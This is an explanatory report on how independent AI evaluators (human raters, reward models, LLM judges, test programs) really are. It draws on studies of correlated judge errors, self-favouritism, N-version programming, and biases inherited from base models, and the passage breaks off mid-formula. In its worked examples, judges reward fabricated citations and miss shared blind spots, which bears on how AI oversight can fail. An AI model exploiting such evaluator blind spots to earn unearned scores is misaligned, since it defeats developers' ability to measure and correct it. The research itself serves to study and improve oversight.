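# Evaluator Independence in AI Training: Separate Models, Shared Errors

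## What would it mean for an evaluator to be independent?

In AI training, an evaluator is whatever grades a model's answers, and it is independent to the degree that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model and of other evaluators. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, and much of this involves grading its answers and making those with good grades more likely. An evaluator can be wrong about the same things as the model it grades, and then its approval adds little evidence that an answer is good, even though people often trust the grades because they come from a separate system.

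In this report, the *producer* is the model in training, and the *evaluator* is whatever scores its answers. The *criterion* is the quality that developers want the score to measure, such as correctness or real benefit to the user.

### One turn of the training loop

A training step works roughly as follows. The training software draws a prompt, such as a user's question or a maths problem, from a large stock. The producer writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The evaluator gives each answer a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the producer's weights, the billions of numerical settings that determine its output, to make answers like the high scorers more probable and answers like the low scorers less probable. The update uses only these scores, with no separate measure of an answer's true quality. The software repeats this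 over many thousands of prompts. The general method is reinforcement learning, whose literature calls the producer the *policy*.

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual order of work: instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, then the fitting of a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. The reward model exists to save money. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people compare a limited number of answer pairs, and a second language model learns to predict their choices and then supplies the scores. If raters preferred answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$, the usual fitting procedure minimises

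$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so a reward model that overrates both answers by the same amount incurs no extra loss.

### Where the standard comes from

The score can come from a human rater, a reward model, an LLM judge or a program. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the automatic metrics researchers use to test models do the same job under different names, since both take generated text and measure how good it is. They differ in where the standard comes from.

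A human rater follows written guidelines and relies on personal knowledge and taste for cases the guidelines do not cover. A reward model learns its standard from preference data, which records the answers raters chose. This data does not separate raters' considered judgements from their habits, so the model learns both.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Its standard comes partly from the prompt and partly from its own training. The prompt may contain a rubric, which a language model may also have written. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model turns a question and a reference answer into a weighted checklist. Some items are essential, and a response that omits them is invalid. Others cover important reasoning, optional style, or common pitfalls.

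An evaluator can be a program that compares the producer's final answer with a stored one or runs the producer's code against test cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with such a program, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as RLHF's objective with the reward model replaced. Whoever wrote the stored answers or the tests set the program's standard.

Developers mix these. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that simple rules and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, developers have traditionally paid for extensive human annotation and fitted a reward model to it. DeepSeek now uses an LLM judge guided by rubrics for these tasks, with only a small set of human annotations.

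### Degrees of separation

In DeepSeek's design, the model being trained both produces the answers and grades them, and the same training run improves it at both tasks. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its grading and makes the scores robust. The producer and evaluator share the same weights, so they are as close as they can be.

A slightly more independent evaluator starts as a copy of the same base model. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) deliberately started its reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model, so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Its developers worried that an evaluator lacking some of the producer's knowledge might reward fabrications. This is a real argument for using closely related models, and anyone who recommends more distant ones has to answer it. However, starting from the same model does not help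 with matters on which both copies are wrong.

A model from a different family is more distant, though "family" is a loose word. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. The two may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, because developers either fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output. Or the two may belong to one family, with a common architecture and largely overlapping pretraining data. Inheritance through output can cross company lines, and outsiders may never learn of it because most developers do not disclose their training data. One company may also make more than one family. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) counts Gemini and Gemma as separate families, although Google makes both.

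An evaluator can also be something other than a language model, either a human rater or an exact check, such as a program that multiplies out a proposed factorisation.

This ordering describes *architectural separation*, meaning which weights, designs and makers the two parties have in common. Knowing what they share is not enough to predict where their errors will fall. Li and colleagues found that favouritism could vary widely even when the relationship between judge and student stayed the same. They trained small student models on text from one large model and then had that same large model judge the students. For students built on Mistral-7B, their measure of favouritism averaged 23.6 percent when the two judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

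*AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, offers a second case. Four of the models it tested each shared a vendor with one of its three judges. For each of those models, the researchers replaced the same-vendor judge with one from DeepSeek and regraded 250 samples. The share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and none of the changes was statistically detectable. This is fair evidence against vendor favouritism in this setting, but weaker evidence of independence, because a replacement judge with the same blind spot would also have given similar ratings.

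An evaluator that is very different from the producer can still share its errors. A human rater may have learned a popular myth from the same web pages that were in the producer's training data. A test suite may omit the empty list, the same input the producer's code fails to handle.

Some writers reject the idea that language models can be more or less independent of one another. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) contends that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can repair it. If that were right, measuring errors would be irrelevant. But the argument is about what entitles someone to believe a verdict, and it seems to rule out good evidence. If a judge catches nine in ten of a producer's mistakes on questions with known answers, its verdict on the next question of that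 type is evidence, whatever kind of system the judge is. The strength of that evidence depends on which questions the judge gets wrong.

### Errors, given the truth

Philosophers have met the same problem in jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when a majority is more reliable than its members. These theorems go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the classical ones assume that the members are independent. Even voters who never meet share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and these common causes make their votes correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to suppose that votes are statistically independent whenever no voter influences another.

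Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe a case where sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Suppose the defendant is innocent. One juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the next juror will also acquit. The votes carry information about each other even though the jurors have not communicated.

The example also shows why a definition of independence has to hold the truth fixed. Two competent evaluators will give similar scores simply because both respond to quality, and nobody would want them to stop. *Statistical independence* therefore means that once true quality is fixed, one party's error tells you nothing about the other's. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two errors and $q$ for true quality,

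$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid q) = P(E_1 \mid q)\,P(E_2 \mid q).$$

A rate of agreement cannot show whether two evaluators make independent errors. Gehrmann had language models decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89 percent of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Two judges with independent errors would agree 89 percent of the time if each were right about 94 percent of the time. Two much less accurate judges would also agree that often if they made mostly the same mistakes. The models Gehrmann tested matched the human labels on only 70 to 74 percent of summaries, which suggests that the models share mistakes, although some of the labels are also wrong.

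Two unrelated models will both tend to fail on a very hard question, so shared failure alone does not show that they are dependent. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore test for independence among questions of equal difficulty, where one independent model's failure should not predict another's. They also check whether models fail in the same way, because choosing the same wrong option out of several is stronger evidence of a common cause than both being wrong. Claims that judges favour their own work need similar caution. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may just be weak on that question, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts that preference as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the judge's preference for an equally poor answer by another model.

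Independence given true quality is a more useful standard than independence given true quality and other facts, because it bears on whether a second opinion adds information about quality. If enough facts are added to the condition, independence holds almost by definition. The jurors' votes, for example, are unrelated again once the sunshine is known, but that is of little use to a court or a developer. If two judges have absorbed the same false belief, their errors may well be independent given that belief, but both will usually be wrong on questions it touches, and the developer does not know which questions those are.

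### The additive model

A simple equation puts this into numbers. For judge $j$ and answer $a$,

$$s_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a),$$

or in words: score = true quality + shared error + judge-specific error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this form for panels of judges, as does Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, who traces it to older work in psychometrics and to the study of medical tests for which no perfect reference test exists.

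Suppose a user asks whether vitamin C shortens a cold, and two LLM judges grade three answers from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. Answer A says that regular supplements shorten colds slightly and cites a real review. Answer B says that vitamin C halves the length of a cold and cites a review that does not exist. Answer C gives the same finding as A in one dense paragraph, without a reference. Neither judge looks up references, and judge 2 marks down dense paragraphs.

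| Answer | True accuracy | Shared error | Judge 1's own error | Judge 2's own error | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | +6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 7 | 4 |

The judges agree on A and B, but they are right about A and make the same mistake about B. The scores alone don't show this difference. The judges disagree only about C, which is accurate. A developer who used disagreement to decide what to recheck would recheck C and accept B. Training on the average score would reinforce B as strongly as A.

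More judges would help C. If the judge-specific errors are independent of one another and of the shared error, Afrin and Shihab show that the error in the average of $J$ judges has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If the judges' errors have a shared variance of 1 and a judge-specific variance of 4, the variance of their average error is 5 with one judge, 2 with four and 1.04 with a hundred. Adding judges never reduces the shared part, and the shared part is not always small. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole set.

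Independence from the producer also matters, although the producer gives no scores. When the producer writes a wrong answer because it learned something false, and the evaluator learned the same thing, the shared error greatly inflates the scores of the answers that most need correcting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves.

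A single shared term is a simplification, because judges from one family may share errors that the rest of the panel lacks. Sunkavalli built a check for whether real scores fit the one-term model, and both of the real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of LLMs from six providers, failed it. The equation helps distinguish the concepts, but whether it describes a particular panel needs to be tested.

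### When a common habit does no harm

Some things that evaluators have in common are not shared errors in this sense. Suppose two judges are meant to score correctness, but both give higher marks to short sentences. If every answer to a prompt has short sentences, this bias raises all the scores equally. Afrin and Shihab distinguish such constant offsets from errors that vary between answers, because a constant offset cannot change which answer wins. It has little effect in most training, where what matters is how an answer scores relative to the alternatives. If the judges only mark answers right or wrong, and sentence length never changes a verdict, the bias has no effect.

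If the criterion is correctness, a preference for brisk answers becomes a *criterion-relevant bias*, a systematic error that moves scores on the criterion itself, once a brisk wrong answer outscores a long-winded right one. If the criterion is readability for ten-year-olds, the same preference may be part of what the developer wants the judges to reward. A list of the judges' stylistic preferences is therefore little help in identifying bias until someone has said what the score should measure and has some outside evidence about it. In Sunkavalli's analysis, outside evidence is needed because a bias that affects every judge and every reference answer equally is mathematically indistinguishable from quality, so the calculation counts it as quality without warning.

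### Built separately, erring separately, run separately

An evaluator can also be called "independent" because of who employs it. Software engineers separated some of these meanings when they checked flight software for the Space Shuttle. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* calls independence the "most misunderstood" feature of outside checking and divides it into three parts. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence lets the checkers decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget.

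Managerial and financial independence concern who runs the check. They protect against pressure, such as a budget cut just before an awkward finding. Technical independence means building the check separately, and is intended to keep the checkers from repeating the developers' errors. The committee recognized that this might not always work, so it wanted extra tests of any developers' tools the checkers had to borrow, in case a shared tool hid errors in the software.

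Work on AI evaluation still confuses these meanings. *aipsy-judge* (2026) presents a specialised judge of the psychological safety of chatbots and describes it as structurally independent, on the grounds that a psychologist's corrections shaped it and that judges from the big vendors share the blind spots of their vendors' training. This is a claim about errors, so comparing the judges' errors can test it. The paper adds that the independence is also literal, since the study was self-funded and had no relationship with a vendor. Self-funding is a good reason to expect candour, but it isn't evidence about which harmful replies the judge misses. An outside auditor with its own budget could use a copy of the producer as its judge and miss much of what the producer misses. An engineer on the developer's payroll who checks the producer's sums with a calculator has no organisational independence,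 but the check's errors are almost certainly unrelated to the producer's.

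## Do separately built models make different mistakes?

Models from different makers share far more mistakes than they would by chance. Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

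### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work, wrote 27 Pascal programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

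Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would lead one to expect only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results at a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis.

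Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed and promoted the method, objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had published no test of independence, and that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had also found that failures were not independent. Their reply also reports that majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 inputs per million for a single program to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one per million.

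### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even when nobody copies and nobody shares a textbook. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a simple model. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programmers at random, both programs fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

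$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the value expected under independence. The excess is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

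That excess is small because the two conditions are so similar. Suppose instead that 1 percent of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs on average, and two programs fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

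Some of the correlation between language models' errors in the studies below must also come from hard questions. The cause makes no difference to someone who relies on a panel's verdict. As Knight and Leveson wrote of programs that fail on the same input, "it merely matters that they do". But the cause matters for fixing the problem, since a new model with different training data may help if the old ones learned the same falsehood, but not if the question is very hard.

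Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen. When these programs ran on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. A few bugs recurred across agents and programming languages. Voting again helped a good deal. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

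The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though Knight and Leveson considered the same document unambiguous. If the newer reading is right, some of the overlap comes from the task itself, and a more varied set of builders would not remove that part. A vague grading rubric could have the same effect on a panel of judges.

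### Choosing the same wrong answer

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same multiple-choice questions, a much larger sample than a programming class. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71. To exclude agreement on correct answers, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

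When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

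More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, when both models in a pair are wrong, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models do. Having the same maker adds only 2 points, so two strong models from different companies can be more alike in their errors than two weak ones from the same company. Shared origins mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, the same maker adds 7, and a shared base architecture adds 8.

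The chance rate is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers because it treats all wrong options as equally attractive. A good exam question has at least one wrong option that is nearly right. If competent readers who make a mistake all choose that option, models will converge on it without having learned anything false from each other, and better models may converge more because they have ruled out the implausible options. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which weakens the case that the errors have a common origin. It doesn't solve the problem of using one model to grade another, since the grader still tends to favor the same wrong option as the model it grades.

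They also measured how this affects grades, using the answers of the most accurate Helm model from each company as the answer key for all the others. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as right, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had erred. The test is cruder than actual practice, since a real LLM judge reads the answer before grading it and might accept an argument it would not have produced itself.

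### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that do read the answers. They needed a measure of how alike two models are that high accuracy would not inflate, and built one called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

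Here $c_{\text{obs}}$, the observed agreement, is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and 1 means complete agreement.

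Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions and are fully confident in every answer. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The 80 percent raw agreement is much less alarming than it sounds, because most of it is on correct answers.

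Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models to about 8,700 hard questions, marking each answer right or wrong without a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects real quality, because better models are both right more often and more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

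Excluding a model from judging its own answers, as several leaderboards do, therefore leaves part of the favouritism in place. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) more recently compared judges on panels and found that all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family.

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity increases with capability. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. Hard questions could explain this, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but when they checked, they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. This preliminary check on two benchmarks suggests that difficulty is not the main reason.

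A supervisor whose errors differ from the student's may also be a better teacher. In *weak-to-strong* training, a large model learns from a smaller model's labels and often outperforms it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their supervisor was less similar to them. The students started at 75.1 percent accuracy, 4.1 points below their supervisors, which had already been trained on the task. By the end, the students had gained 7.4 points.

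Some of this gain came from knowledge the students lacked. The researchers looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong after training on the true answers. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42 percent of these correctly. The raw correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for how much more accurate the supervisor was, so most of the raw correlation probably reflects the supervisors' skill. No one has shown that making a supervisor less similar would cause a larger gain. Testing this would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

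### How many judges is a panel worth?

If two judges share half their errors, a panel of them is worth more than one judge and less than two. The *effective number of judges* makes this exact. Suppose $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $v$, and every pair of judges has error correlation $\rho$. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big).$$

The average of $n$ independent errors has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives

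$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of judges is $k$ when $\rho = 0$ and falls to one when $\rho = 1$. When $\rho > 0$, it approaches $1/\rho$ as $k$ grows but never exceeds it. In the additive model of scores, $\rho$ is the shared fraction of the error variance. For example, if the shared variance is 1 and the judge-specific variance is 4, then $\rho = 0.2$, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five independent judges.

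*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this to a panel of nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge made an error when it departed from their most common label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so

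$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18,$$

with a ceiling of 1/0.391, or about 2.6, for any number of similar judges. The first five judges already supply 1.96 of the 2.18.

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0 percent, and its best member reached 71.8 percent alone. On two other similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This doesn't mean a single judge is safer in practice, because a developer would need the correct labels to know which judge was best.

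All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. A developer who accepts every unanimous verdict on this task without checking would get about one wrong label in every eleven.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought, made the results slightly worse. The correlation rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. Perhaps judges that reason in similar ways make the same mistakes, though the study did not test that explanation. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output made almost no difference.

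Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the panel contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, which is too few to settle how much family matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, has many more. Its 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family improved the panel more than adding another prompt. The 21 configurations were still worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members, much as three-version voting helped with the missile programs.

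### Testing the objections

In these inference tasks, an "error" is a departure from the most common human label, which can be wrong or have little support. On the 51 items where all nine judges erred, an average of 35 percent of the human raters chose the panel's answer, and on 22 of those items no label received half of the human votes. Some of these errors are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number of judges was 1.99.

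Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shared errors. The study grouped items by how much the human raters disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This preserved the effect of difficulty but removed everything else the judges had in common. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. In a related calculation, difficulty explained about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy with three difficulty levels, and 13.5 percent with ten.

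These controls account only for items that are hard for people. An item that is easy for people but hard for every language model still shows up as correlation. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, $\theta(x)$ is high on that item for the population of language models and low for the population of human raters. It is reasonable for the analysis to count such items, because they are what a developer worries about when models grade models. However, the study cannot determine whether the models all learned the same falsehood or are all bad at the same kind of reasoning.

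The comparison with human raters deserves the most caution. Human panels came out at 4.0 to 5.8 effective raters, about twice the figure for the models. The study simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, which treats the raters as interchangeable. A real team that trained together on one set of guidelines might be more alike than strangers drawn from a pool. The standard also favors the human raters, because the correct label is whatever most of them chose. It is therefore nearly impossible for most of them to be wrong on the same item, whereas all nine models can be. People may well be less correlated than models on this task, but the factor of two is not a reliable estimate of how much less.

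### Larger and newer panels

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried a larger panel of 32 models on the same three inference datasets. Counted in the same way, this panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the panel of nine.

They also showed that the count depends on what it measures. Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third. A right-or-wrong count treats judges that pick the second and third labels as making the same error, although they differ from the human raters in different directions. Li, Yu and Li therefore estimated how many randomly chosen people would match the full spread of human labels as closely as the 32 judges did, and got between 2.3 and 3.8. It would take between 4.2 and 6.5 people to show as much variety in their departures from that spread, but variety alone is a poor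 guide to accuracy, since judges can be wrong in many different ways and still have an average far from the truth. The figure of two effective votes therefore applies to right-or-wrong errors on particular tasks, and the same panel is slightly more informative about how divided people are on a question.

The choice of judges made some difference. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised the variety measure by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, which fits the leaderboard evidence that strong models make the same mistakes. However, finding good swaps required labelled data.

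### A different kind of judge

The judges so far were all general-purpose language models that write text. A system with a different design might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two *decision models*, which read a text and a list of criteria and return only a probability for each permitted grade. The paper compared these two models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive 2026 language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded.

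The most striking result is that the language models usually repeated the decision models' most confident errors. From each of seven sets of texts, the researchers took the 12 wrong grades about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 cases, or 96 percent, against an expected 50 percent. The researchers calculated the expected rate from how often each language model gave that wrong grade on other texts with the same criterion and the same correct grade, so a general tendency to give low grades would not produce the excess. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5 percent against an expected 48. When the researchers replaced the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies, the figures were still 95 percent for Jev and 80 percent for the Decider.

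Confident errors are a small sample and show the most overlap. Across all of Jev's errors on the seven sets, the overlap was still substantial, at 9 to 34 points above expectation. This limits the benefit of a common way to save money, which is to let a cheap judge handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a better one. With the inexpensive language models as the second judge, no such arrangement beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen in hindsight.

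The Decider is more similar to other language models than its design suggests. Its makers fine-tuned it from a Qwen language model, and their training code uses a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label synthetic examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. The experiment therefore shows that a different output format does not guarantee different errors, but it provides less evidence about the effect of different training.

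The Decider did differ from the three language models on one set, essays by learners of English. In its better format it matched the human grade 51 percent of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the others, while the language models matched it between 14 and 30 percent of the time. The Decider's most confident errors on these essays were no more likely than expected to reappear in the language models' grades. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for this.

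Rao and Callison-Burch also leave open why the judges' errors overlap. The judges may all read criteria too literally, hesitate to award top grades or have absorbed similar habits from their training data. The raters had each benchmark's original instructions while the judges worked from rewritten rubrics, so the judges may all have lacked the same unwritten conventions. On the sets with several raters per text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters themselves disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the rewritten rubrics to untrained human readers. If those readers made the same mistakes as the judges, the rubrics would be largely to blame, and a panel of entirely unrelated models would probably make those mistakes too.

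## How do evaluators and models come to share a bias?

Hard questions and vague rubrics can make unrelated models fail on the same tasks. Models can also inherit the same bias from a common starting model, from text that one of them wrote, or from the same web pages. A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Controlled experiments have traced biases to starting models and to model-written text, but the case for shared web pages still rests mostly on inference.

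### A common starting model

Developers usually build a reward model by fitting an existing language model to preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting model survives this training. They studied ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

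The researchers use a method called exhaustive token search. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", pair it with every token in the vocabulary as the answer, and record each score. Testing every token guarantees that they find the reward model's highest-scoring one-token answer. An earlier study by the same group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to "Freedom".

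To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They scored nouns from two lists compiled by psychologists. *Communion* words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship, and *agency* words concern individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability. Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than Llama-based ones did. This reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

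Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models preferred communion words to agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models by comparing the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assign to 82 of these nouns as answers. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it was there before any training on preference data.

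A second check treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Reversing that calculation gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

$$r(x,y) = a\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

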